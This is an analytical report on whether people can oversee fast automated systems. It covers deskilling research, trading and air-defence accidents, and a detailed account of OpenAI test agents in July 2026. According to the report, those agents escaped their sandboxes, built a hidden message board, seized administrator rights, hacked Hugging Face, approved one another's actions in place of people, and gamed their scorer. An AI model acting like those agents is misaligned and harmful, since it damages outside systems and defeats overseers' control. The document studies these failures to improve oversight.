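Mitchell and colleagues argue that the problem gets worse with time because "oversight degrades the overseer". People who delegate work to agents have fewer chances to look for evidence, compare explanations and practise the job. They become worse at judging the agent's output, so they rely on the agent more and practise even less. Newcomers may never acquire the skills.

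Training can also weaken oversight. Companies commonly train language models on people's reactions to their output. A tired supervisor may approve a plan because it reads smoothly. If the company counts her approval as a success, training can push the model towards confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make careless approval more likely. This can happen without the model or the company intending it, whenever approval is treated as proof of correct work.

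Mitchell and colleagues cite studies of lost skill and weaker critical thinking among people who use automation, including early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But writing an essay differs from supervising an agent, and they call for more research in the settings where companies use agents. The drop during a session in Anthropic's experiment is consistent with tiredness or habit, which a break might fix, and is little evidence that skills fade over months. In Anthropic's usage data, experienced users interrupt more often, which is some evidence against a loss of skill.

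The training argument is a prediction about what could happen. It is easier to test than the loss of skill, because a company can independently check whether the work people approved was right.

Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies, which they want companies to combine:

| Remedy | An example |
|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The engineer records her own decision before she sees the agent's |
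| Decision design | The agent completes a set of related changes and submits them for a single review |
| Behavioural monitoring | The company plants a known error and checks whether she catches it |
| Training and exercises | She regularly does the job without AI |
| Workload and scheduling | She takes compulsory breaks and rotates between tasks |
| Role design | Her pay and targets do not reward her for approving more |

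Breaks, rotation and planted errors look the most promising, because they still work when a reviewer's judgement is failing and she doesn't realise it. Airlines already use something similar to the exercises. The Straits Times notes that they encourage pilots to fly by hand now and then to keep up their skills. It is harder to get users to accept friction, since early evidence suggests that they dislike systems that make them rely less on the AI. A manager could use monitoring data to judge an employee's performance, and a reviewer who knows the company times her may simply leave each change on the screen for longer.

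Mitchell and colleagues also answer three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page to read, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise an action in the middle of a long plan, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The difference between the tools is real, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had already adapted in one useful way, by dividing jobs into parts small enough to check.

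Other critics expect better explanations and records to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these help, but argue that explanations can be wrong or create misplaced trust, and that no interface can make up for a reviewer's exhaustion or lack of expertise. The study with the green ticks supports their point about trust.

The last objection is that people won't need to supervise AI systems once training makes their goals match ours. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated this, and that training on human preferences depends on the same unreliable approvals. Their reply does not address a more modest version of the objection. An automatic check that blocks 89 per cent of dangerous commands could make human approval of routine commands pointless long before anyone has solved the general problem of matching goals.

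### What would a slower system change?

If the shop's agent updated one price a second instead of ten, it would get 120 prices wrong in two minutes instead of 1,200. If the 1,000 agents each took two reviewable actions an hour instead of 20, reviewing them would take 17 people instead of 167. Slowing the system reduces these failures in direct proportion, as would a faster way of stopping it or a larger staff.

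If the agent worked more slowly, approval fatigue would ease somewhat because reviewers would see fewer prompts in a session. Automation bias, unfamiliar code and unquestioned assumptions would remain. Engineers' loss of skill depends mainly on how much of the work they hand over, since a slow agent that does all of it leaves them as little practice as a fast one.

A slow agent gives its supervisor more time to intervene, but it can also make supervision worse by giving them a reason to leave. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, many participants wanted to leave Magentic-UI running and do something else, largely because it took so long. Some then found it hard to work out what had happened while they were away.

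A company can measure how much of its oversight problem comes from speed and volume. Reid and colleagues suggest inserting known errors into the work and counting how many the reviewers catch. For old cases with no known answer, the company can first have people judge them with enough time and resources, then see what reviewers catch under the normal load. If reviewers find 80 per cent of the errors with plenty of time and 30 per cent on an ordinary day, slowing the agents or hiring more reviewers could recover up to 50 percentage points. The remaining 20 per cent of errors would need a different remedy, such as better-trained reviewers or an independent test of the result.

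The test is also fairer to the reviewers. An engineer who must approve a change every 30 seconds, without the authority to slow the agents down, can end up responsible for errors she had little chance of catching. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, whom the Straits Times column quotes, calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the person takes the blame when the whole system fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

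## What happened when trading and air defence took people out of fast decisions?

Traders and air-defence crews handed fast decisions to machines long before AI agents existed, and official investigators have examined the worst accidents in detail. Automation made shares cheaper to trade and gave ships and troops a chance against missiles that arrive within a minute, but it also allowed small mistakes to do great damage. People were often present, but they misread the situation or trusted the machine.

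### What faster trading bought

On a stock exchange, people and programs post offers to buy or sell at stated prices. The spread is the gap between the highest price offered by a buyer and the lowest price asked by a seller, and anyone who buys and immediately resells loses the spread on each share. If the spread on a share narrows from five cents to two, an investor who buys and resells 1,000 shares saves $30. A market is liquid if people can trade large amounts without moving the price much.

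The economists Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011) tested the effect of automation in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* In 2003, the New York Stock Exchange began to publish its price quotes automatically, adding stocks in stages over several months. Trading programs depend on fresh quotes, so the change helped them more than it helped people. The economists compared stocks before and after the switch and found that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads, mainly for large companies. One reason is that a program can withdraw an offer within milliseconds when news makes it out of date. Dealers lose money when somebody accepts an outdated offer, so a dealer who avoids these losses can afford to ask for a smaller margin. Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, likewise cite research that credits high-frequency trading, the fastest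 kind, with narrower spreads, quicker execution and prices that better reflect available information.

A trader gains from speed mainly by being ahead of other traders. Suppose 1,000 shares are on offer at $50.00 on one exchange when the price elsewhere rises to $50.02. The first program to buy them makes $20, and a program that arrives a millisecond later makes nothing. Sandberg calls this a "winner take all" dynamic. It explains the billion-dollar race that *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (Johnson, Zhao and colleagues, 2012) describes, in which companies planned a new transatlantic cable to save 5 milliseconds and one supplier launched a chip that prepares a trade in 740 nanoseconds. Braun and colleagues note that competition among the fast traders may have reduced their earnings after the financial crisis. Few could afford to go back to human speed, though,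 and by 2019 algorithms were trading 92 per cent of US share volume, according to *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025).

### Twenty minutes on 6 May 2010

Trading programs can withdraw their offers in milliseconds and leave a market with almost no buyers, as happened in the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. Staff of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published their findings that September. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page includes both the findings and the preliminary report.

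The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. A mutual fund company wanted to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against falling share prices. It used a program that aimed to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price and however quickly that sold the contracts. The joint report gives this sequence, in New York time:

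| Time | What happened in the E-mini market |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The fund's program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, who had been buying, start selling too, and the price falls about 3 per cent |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | They trade over 27,000 contracts, largely with one another, but add only about 200 to their holdings; the price falls another 1.7 per cent |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's computer pauses trading for five seconds |
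| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, the price steadies and soon starts to rise |
| About 2:51 | The fund's program finishes |

The 9 per cent rule helped drive prices down. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in a minute, the program would try to sell 900 in the next. If fast traders then passed the same contracts back and forth until the volume reached 50,000, it would try to sell 4,500. The program sold more as volume rose, as if high volume meant the market could absorb more, but very few of those trades came from traders who wanted to keep the contracts.

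According to CME Group (2010), which runs the futures exchange, the five-second pause led to the recovery by giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. In slides presented that month, the SEC (2010) also dated the start of the rebound to the pause. The timing makes the pause a likely cause, though prices might have recovered anyway because low prices attract buyers. Programs can react well within five seconds, but a person would barely have time to notice that trading had stopped, so programs probably placed most of the new orders.

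The pause did not cover individual shares, which kept falling. Many trading firms had set their programs to stop when prices moved too far, so that people could decide whether it was safe to continue. Each firm was being careful, but together they removed most of the remaining buyers. For some sell orders, the only offers left were a penny a share. Dealers had posted these placeholders because the rules required them to quote a price, and they never expected anyone to accept them. The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points, but by 3 p.m. most shares had returned to roughly their earlier prices. The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

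Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, wrote that there was "no one culprit". In *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010) says the markets were already nervous about bad economic news from Europe, and sellers were struggling to find buyers before the fund's program added its orders. The joint report, however, notes that the same fund company had once made a sale of similar size using a mixture of human decisions and automated orders, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours. This time the program sold that many in about twenty minutes. A trader watching the price would probably have slowed down, and so would a program with a price limit.

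### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a brokerage that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, one of its programs made 4 million trades by mistake in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the fault back nine years.

The program was a router that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. It contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg counted the shares it had bought or sold so that it could stop once an order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved this counter to another part of the router and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

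In July 2012, Knight prepared the router for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. Knight's engineers reused the on-off setting that had once activated Power Peg, intending to delete the old function at the same time. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. Knight did not require a second person to check the work, so nobody noticed.

From about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Trading opened at 9:30. The seven updated servers worked correctly, but on the eighth, the new setting switched on Power Peg, which sent millions of orders for 212 customer orders because its check for when to stop no longer worked.

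At the opening, senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account that held trades Knight's systems couldn't match to an order. But several sources fed that account, so they could not quickly tell where the trades came from. Their monitoring screen did not display the account's limit, sent no alerts, and fell behind when volume was high. Knight also had no instructions for when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, and those servers started running Power Peg too.

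By the time Knight stopped the router, the firm had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not have. Over the 45 minutes, the router averaged roughly 1,500 trades a second and added almost $2.5 million a second to Knight's unwanted positions. The account involved had a $2 million limit, but nothing connected that limit to the router. At the average rate, an automatic stop at the limit would have acted within the first second.

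Nobody could have approved 1,500 trades a second, but a person could have prevented the accident beforehand. The SEC found that a second technician checking the installation could have spotted the missed server, and that proper monitoring of the e-mails could also have prevented the losses. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that desk's system without asking whether its other systems could also send wrong orders.

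The losses nearly bankrupted Knight, and it paid a $12 million fine (Los Angeles Times, *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine*, 2013). According to the law firm WilmerHale, the fine came from the SEC's first enforcement action under a November 2010 rule requiring brokers to have controls against erroneous orders. Knight had reviewed its own compliance with the rule and found that it complied, but the review mainly listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended.

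### Crashes shorter than a second

People at Knight had time to act and used it badly, but some price swings end before anyone could react. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013) argue in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* that such events belong to a new kind of market in which only machines set prices.

For their 2012 preprint, they searched price records with millisecond timing for cases where a share price moved at least ten times in a row in the same direction and changed by more than 0.8 per cent, all in under 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes. Gizmodo gives the period as January 2006 to February 2011, which works out at about 14 events per trading day across the market.

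Johnson and colleagues then examined how the sizes of these events were distributed. Price changes over longer periods tend to follow a power law, in which doubling the size of an event always divides its frequency by about the same number. Events that lasted more than a second fitted this pattern well. The fit broke down when the sample included crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds or spikes shorter than about 950. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds just to realise that her king is in checkmate. The researchers therefore interpret the break as the point where people lose their influence on prices.

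They explain it with a model of crowding. Each of N traders chooses among strategies based on the last m price movements, and there are 2<sup>m+1</sup> distinct strategies. With m = 3 there are only 16, so 1,000 traders must share them, about 60 to each. When one strategy signals a sale, all the traders using it sell together. With m = 10 there are 2,048 strategies, and traders seldom happen to act together. Very fast programs must be simple and can use little past information, so their m is small. Quadrupling the number of traders makes price fluctuations four times as large in the crowded market, but only about twice as large when strategies are plentiful.

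The model shows that crowded programs could cause such crashes, but not that they did. An ordinary large order can produce the same pattern. Suppose buyers have offered to buy 100 shares at each of eleven prices, from $50.00 down to $49.50 in five-cent steps. A single order to sell 1,100 shares would use up all these offers. The record would show eleven trades within a few milliseconds, with ten downward steps and a total fall of 1 per cent, even if the seller had typed the order by hand.

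Braun and colleagues tested this explanation on 5,529 events in large US stocks in 2007 and 2008. For each event, they measured the biggest single jump in the best available price, which shows how far one order moved the market. In 57 per cent of crashes and 60 per cent of spikes, one order moved the price by at least 0.5 per cent. They conclude that most events did not need a chain reaction between programs. That conclusion is generous, because the average event moved the price by about 1.4 or 1.5 per cent, roughly three times as much. Their stricter count is more convincing. In 40 to 45 per cent of events, one order was enough to meet the 0.8 per cent criterion. Their data recorded times only to the second, and a program could have placed any of the large orders.

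Market rules may also contribute. Golub, Keane and Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, studied the four most volatile months between 2006 and 2011. They blamed the division of trading among many exchanges and a type of order that sweeps through several exchanges at once. US rules protected only the best price on each exchange, so a sweeping order could run through the worse prices behind it. Braun and colleagues cite this research as finding that such orders started about 68 per cent of the crashes.

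Henrichs and colleagues, from the same university group as Braun, repeated the analysis with finer timing for 100 heavily traded stocks in 2014 and 2021. They found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, but 444 of the 2021 events were in American Airlines shares on a single day, when traders who had bet against certain stocks were rushing to buy them back. Spreads tended to widen before an event, and the largest jumps followed relatively little trading. Most events came just after the main session opened or closed, when many offers disappear from the market. Henrichs and colleagues conclude that brief shortages of offers explain the events better than programs reacting to one another, though they don't rule out other causes.

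This evidence weakens the claim that a new population of machines caused the crashes. It also suggests why bank shares were the most affected, a pattern that Johnson and colleagues had linked to the financial crisis. In 2008, the bank Goldman Sachs had 124 events and Apple had nine, and Braun and colleagues found many more gaps between the offers for Goldman's shares than for Apple's. But nobody can step in before such a crash ends, whatever starts it. In the 2007–2008 data, about a quarter of prices had almost recovered after one more trade, while about 30 per cent had regained less than a fifth of the move even after a hundred trades.

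People may also struggle to explain a fast event afterwards. The US Treasury bond market crashed briefly on 15 October 2014. The official report, quoted in *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance*, found no "clear, single cause" even with records of what each participant had traded.

### Seconds to stop a missile

In air defence, the attacker determines how long the defenders have to decide. A missile flying five metres above the sea towards a ship whose radar is 20 metres up is hidden by the curve of the Earth until it is about 28 kilometres away. At 700 metres a second, roughly twice the speed of sound, it arrives 40 seconds later. To hit it at least five kilometres from the ship with an interceptor of the same speed, the crew must fire within about 26 seconds of first seeing it. The engineer who took two minutes to stop the agent changing prices would have been far too late, and several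 missiles at once would leave even less time for each.

Navies therefore let their ships' systems fire by themselves when necessary. Phalanx, a gun that the US Navy has used since 1980 as a last defence, finds, tracks and shoots at incoming objects that match criteria such as speed and direction. Its effective range is only about 1.5 kilometres, which a missile at 700 metres a second covers in about two seconds. In some modes of Aegis, the combat system on larger US warships, the crew must approve each launch. In the most automatic mode, the system fires at anything that meets the crew's preset rules unless someone stops it. The commander then mainly decides when to switch that mode on and which rules to set.

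On land, the US Army's Patriot system works in a similar way. Its software classifies what the radar sees. The operator is in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot succeeded at intercepting ballistic missiles, the task that justified its speed. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot units had engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. It judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. But Patriot units also shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people.

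### The Patriot shootdowns

On 23 March 2003, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, so the Patriot crew believed their battery was under attack. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

The British board of inquiry found several causes. The criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were too broad and not adapted to the weapons Iraq was thought to have. The Tornado did not answer the coded radio query that identifies friendly aircraft, probably because of a power fault. The battery had not yet received its communications equipment, which limited its contact with headquarters and its view of the wider air traffic. The crew had completed their training, but it had taught them to react quickly and trust the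 system, and had given them little practice in recognising false alarms. The board also concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

On 2 April, a Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, explains in *Army of None* (2018) that the unit had kept its launchers on standby as a precaution after the Tornado's loss. When a false missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready, but the system was in automatic mode, so it fired without a further command. In his account, the crew believed they still had a person in the loop, but that person was only on the loop, supervising a system that could fire without approval.

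The Defense Science Board found that Patriot's largely automatic operation, and its crews' training to trust the software, suited a heavy missile attack better than the war they were fighting. That war involved about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties and nine ballistic missiles. If the software had mistaken one sortie in a thousand for a missile, it would have produced 41 false alarms, more than four for every real missile. Not every sortie passed near a Patriot, so the true ratio would have been different, but a crew surrounded by many friendly aircraft and few missiles should doubt an alarm that it would be right to trust during a mass attack. The board recommended giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training, and finding better ways to identify friendly aircraft.

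### Why the remedies differed

After accidents in both fields, exchanges added more automatic stops, while the Defense Science Board wanted more human control. The difference makes sense because a market has a fairly safe default, which is to pause. Traders lose very little if an exchange pauses for five seconds without good reason. US equity futures now pause for two minutes if the price moves more than 3.5 per cent within an hour overnight, according to CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers*. Exchanges can also cancel trades afterwards, as they did in 2010. Air defence has no safe automatic default, because a crew that wrongly holds its fire may die and one that wrongly fires may kill its allies.

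Removing people did the clearest harm in the Flash Crash, where nobody adjusted the fund's sales as the price fell, and on 2 April, if Scharre's account is right. In the other two cases people were present, and their actions made things worse at Knight and directly caused the harm in the Tornado case. Knight's staff had an hour and a half of e-mails before trading began, so speed doesn't explain why they missed the fault. Once trading began, speed made their confusion cost an average of about $10 million a minute. The Tornado crew had much less time, but they also had a wrong classification, a poor view of the air traffic and training that encouraged automation bias. Another minute might have saved the aircraft, but only because the software would have corrected itself.

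An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argues that a person who approves decisions without being able to check them slows a system down without making it safer. It recommends either slowing or narrowing the system until the person can check its decisions, or treating those decisions as autonomous and designing the controls accordingly. Exchanges took the second course. The article also claims that full human control against an opponent acting at machine speed guarantees defeat. That claim is hard to dispute for a missile 40 seconds away. It is weaker for choosing targets from intelligence files, where an army can often take longer, and the article itself treats lethal decisions as the harder case.

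These accidents are an imperfect guide to AI agents. Knight's router could only send orders, and Patriot could only track and fire. Neither made its own plans or looked for a way around attempts to stop it. Their designers could also decide in advance which quantity to limit, such as the size of a position or the movement of a price. An agent that can write code, send messages and change its approach can do harm that no single number would reveal. The record is also one-sided, because investigators study accidents closely but seldom count the times an operator's hesitation prevented one.

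## When AI agents overstepped their instructions, how quickly did people notice?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face cut them off after about two and a half days, but OpenAI took nine days to learn that its agents were responsible. Its staff had seen signs of trouble in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. The delays came mostly from systems that nobody was watching and from warnings that people misjudged or didn't pass on. The agents' speed caused little of the delay, but made it more harmful.

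### The test and the message board

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent receives a program with a known flaw and must exploit that flaw to retrieve a secret string, called the flag. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do without them. It ran each agent in a sandbox, a virtual computer that was supposed to be cut off from the internet and from the other agents. But all of them could install software from the same internal package store.

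OpenAI's technical report on the incident says that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that some of those 198 may be impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to succeed, and found they could leave messages for one another in the package store. The 198 tasks made up 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed there.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did next. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent,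 and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Hugging Face concluded that the agents broke in to steal the test's solutions, according to a summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, think the agents were mainly looking for clues about how the test was scored. Most had already obtained the flag by cheating, but they assumed the scorer would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the break-in could not have raised their scores.

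### Five episodes and their dates

The break-in was one of five connected episodes. The table shows when each began, when the company involved noticed, when somebody stopped it and when the public learned of it.

| What the agents did | Began | Noticed | Stopped | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left one another messages in the package store | 12 May | Late May, by one OpenAI team | 5 July | 5 August |
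| Reached the internet through the store | 26 May | Late May, by the same team | 5 July | By 5 August |
| Gained administrator rights over the store | 26 June | Related alert on 27 June; full extent on 5 July | 5 July | By 5 August |
| Broke into Hugging Face | 11 July | By 13 July at Hugging Face; 20 July at OpenAI | 13 July | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI |
| Took over an OpenAI research cluster | 19 July | 19 July | From 19 July | By 5 August |

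OpenAI took measures on 5 July, but by 8 July the agents had found new ways to reach the internet and exchange messages. The public learned of the message board only when OpenAI gave a talk at a security conference on 5 August (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). Dating the problem from the first announcement would put its start two months too late.

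### Warnings before the break-in

The first message came from an agent that lacked a file it needed during a training run. It left a note in the package store: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and began adding their own. On 26 May, agents tricked the store into fetching pages from the internet for them. That day, agents in an unrelated job found other people's leaked Hugging Face credentials and used them to set up a relay on the company's website.

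An internal team at OpenAI noticed some of the overstepping almost immediately, when it saw an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. But the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or understand its importance, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The outage came 39 days after the first internet access, which left plenty of time for one team to tell the other.

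Agents gained administrator rights over the package store on Friday 26 June. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged a scan of the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the store as a message board and a route into other systems. The on-call staff still advised that nobody needed to stop the run. The test did not call for an attack on OpenAI's own network, but the scan may have looked like normal behaviour for agents taking a hacking test.

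The agents kept their administrator rights for eight more days. Late on 4 July, they used the store so heavily that it stopped working, and the outage led OpenAI to act. The next day, responders found an unauthorised user and other signs of a takeover. They took the store offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and blocked the known weakness. A smaller group of agents might have gone unnoticed for longer, because it might never have overloaded the store.

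OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, about two days after the rebuilt store came online, agents were on the internet again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier signs as ones OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI failed to act on more signs than it missed. People had seen the message board in May and again in June, and had investigated the takeover of the store before they restarted the tests.

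### A weekend at Hugging Face

On the morning of Friday 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the message board. At 04:38 UTC on Saturday, agents used a specially prepared dataset to extract internal credentials from a Hugging Face server. Those credentials were on the message board 26 minutes later. Hundreds of agents then dropped other projects to join the attack.

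At 16:07, an agent ran its first command on a Hugging Face server. In under 13 hours, the agents went from controlling one part of that system to having administrator rights over several computer clusters.

According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's own reconstruction, several layers of the company's security software flagged parts of the attack while it was under way. But the alerts did not get the priority they deserved, and nobody connected them in time. An AI system that sorts alerts eventually did. The last recorded action came at 14:14 on Monday, after the security team had cut off network access and about 58 hours after the first disclosure of credentials.

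Afterwards, the company changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on "any day of the week", according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which suggests that the weekend contributed to the delay. A person could have acted in time, because eleven and a half hours passed between the first disclosure and the first command. An engineer alerted at 05:00 on Saturday who took two hours to understand the alert and close the opening would have finished nine hours before the agents could run commands.

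Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Of these, 7,677 took place on the Saturday, an average of one every 11 seconds. Spread over 700 agents, that is only 11 actions each for the whole day. Each agent was busier than that, because the records leave out much of what the agents did, but much of the pace evidently came from the number of agents rather than the speed of any one of them.

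The message board made those numbers more dangerous. Once an agent had shared a credential, others could still use it after that agent was shut down. Wijk and colleagues found that agents also divided up the work, with one coordinator sending hundreds of assignments. Some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which an agent working alone would have had no reason to do.

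Early on 12 July, many of the agents' runs ended at about the same time, including those of all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified. The researchers could not establish why. Activity fell sharply more than a day before Hugging Face cut off access, so its defenders were not the only reason the attack slowed down.

### Agents that asked one another for permission

Some agents stopped and waited for permission, but they asked other agents rather than people. They developed shared signals such as HOLD, VETO and STOP to avoid interfering with one another's work. One agent announced that it was preparing to copy a dataset and asked the others to hold. Another wrote in its reasoning that it could wait for a "GO" and ask permission.

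In another case OpenAI describes, an agent was about to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. It wrote in its reasoning, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm," and paused. Another agent then wrote GO on the message board and set a six-minute deadline.

A person could have used a pause like this to refuse, but nobody was part of the exchange. Other agents also recognised that the attack was outside their instructions. Even so, of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon joined in. Many reasoned that the research would help the group. Recognising that it is overstepping therefore does little to restrain an agent if its only source of approval is other agents with the same aim.

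### How OpenAI found out

When Hugging Face announced the break-in on Thursday 16 July, it did not know whose agents were responsible. Neither did OpenAI, which contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

Meanwhile, the agents had returned to OpenAI's network. On 13 July, they had stolen the key that the package store used to sign administrators' credentials. OpenAI didn't notice for six days. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found the key among files left in the store and used it to make themselves administrators. A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 about unusual activity in the store's accounts. The technical report gives this sequence:

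| Time after the alert | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 hours 40 minutes | Agents read 956 stored secrets, including keys to the package store |
| 3 hours 56 minutes | Agents gain full control of the computer beneath their sandbox |
| 4 hours 45 minutes | An agent creates a new administrator account |
| 5 hours 31 minutes | Agents retrieve the flag for one of their test tasks |
| 5 hours 34 minutes | OpenAI's responders begin stopping the test |

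This was OpenAI's fastest response, but the agents still did most of their damage to the research cluster while staff were responding. Before responders could stop the job that had caused the alert, they had to identify it among the company's many research jobs. They deleted the administrator account about eight hours after the agent created it.

On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because of the break-in. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, this was when OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its role the next day.

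Some copies of the model kept running after the test was stopped. OpenAI reported that all jobs using that family of research models were shut down by 23 July, but it then found one more version running and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the alert.

### Could anyone have read the messages?

Nobody could have kept up with everything the agents wrote. At 30 seconds each, reading the roughly 63,000 messages that were not files would take 525 hours, or 13 working weeks. Wijk and colleagues also had about 1,300 of the agents' full records, which were much longer, often many millions of tokens each. At one million tokens each, reading those records at an ordinary speed would take one person about 32 working years.

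But the volume of entries that made the incident hard to understand should also have made it easier to notice. When OpenAI copied the relevant section of the package store on 20 July, it contained about 20 million entries. About 1.2 million were messages or pieces of files that agents had sent one another. Wijk and colleagues estimate from a first inspection that fewer than 5 per cent of the rest came from ordinary use. An engineer who opened ten entries at random would probably have found at least nine that did not belong there.

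Both investigations relied on AI to go through the records. Hugging Face used it to analyse more than 17,000 events in hours, and estimates that this would usually have taken days. The commercial models it tried first would not process the attack commands, because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to a model it could run on its own computers.

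After the agents had stopped, Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had itself taken part in the incident, to read the agents' records. This used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, far too much for the researchers to check in full. One of its agents left out a large amount of data when preparing a graph, and another invented differences between two sets of records. The researchers caught no deliberate deception, but they could not rule it out.

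The agents' attempts at concealment seem to have added little to the delay. In at least 96 of the records, an agent pretended to run one command while running another. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the agents reasoned about fooling the automatic scorer, not people. However, the investigators could have missed more skilful tampering.

### What slower agents would have changed

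If the agents had worked at a tenth of the speed, the damage would have shrunk much more than the delays. At Hugging Face, they would have needed more than five days, instead of under 13 hours, to get from their first command to control of several clusters, but the company cut them off 46 hours after that command. On 19 July, they would have needed about 39 hours after the alert to take over the underlying computer, but OpenAI began stopping them five and a half hours after the alert.

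Slower agents would have made little difference to how people responded to the warnings in May and June. The team that saw the message board still might not have told the people responsible for security, and the on-call staff could have made the same decision about the June alert. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents with the break-in, mostly because it failed to watch them. Its monitoring of models' written reasoning had focused on its staff's coding agents, not on research runs like these tests.

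This account of who knew what at OpenAI comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Its agreement with METR and Redwood Research did not cover the quality of its safeguards or its response, and the company is still reviewing how it handled the early signs. The account also covers only one chain of incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic has had similar cases and that METR has documented dozens more across the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically, which would also show whether delays like OpenAI's are typical.

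OpenAI claims that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. If so, people would have had enough time to act despite the agents' speed. But the company improved its detection methods after studying this incident, so they may work less well on new kinds of behaviour. Even an earlier alert might not have been enough, since the responders on 27 June received an alert, traced it to the right test and let the test continue.

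## Can safeguards work as fast as the systems they guard?

A safeguard can easily act at machine speed if nobody has to approve each response. A spending limit, for example, can refuse a payment in less than a millisecond. But somebody has to decide beforehand what to refuse, or trust another machine to decide at the time. In June, an automatic rule would have stopped OpenAI's hacking test immediately if someone had written one that covered the case.

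### Limits set in advance

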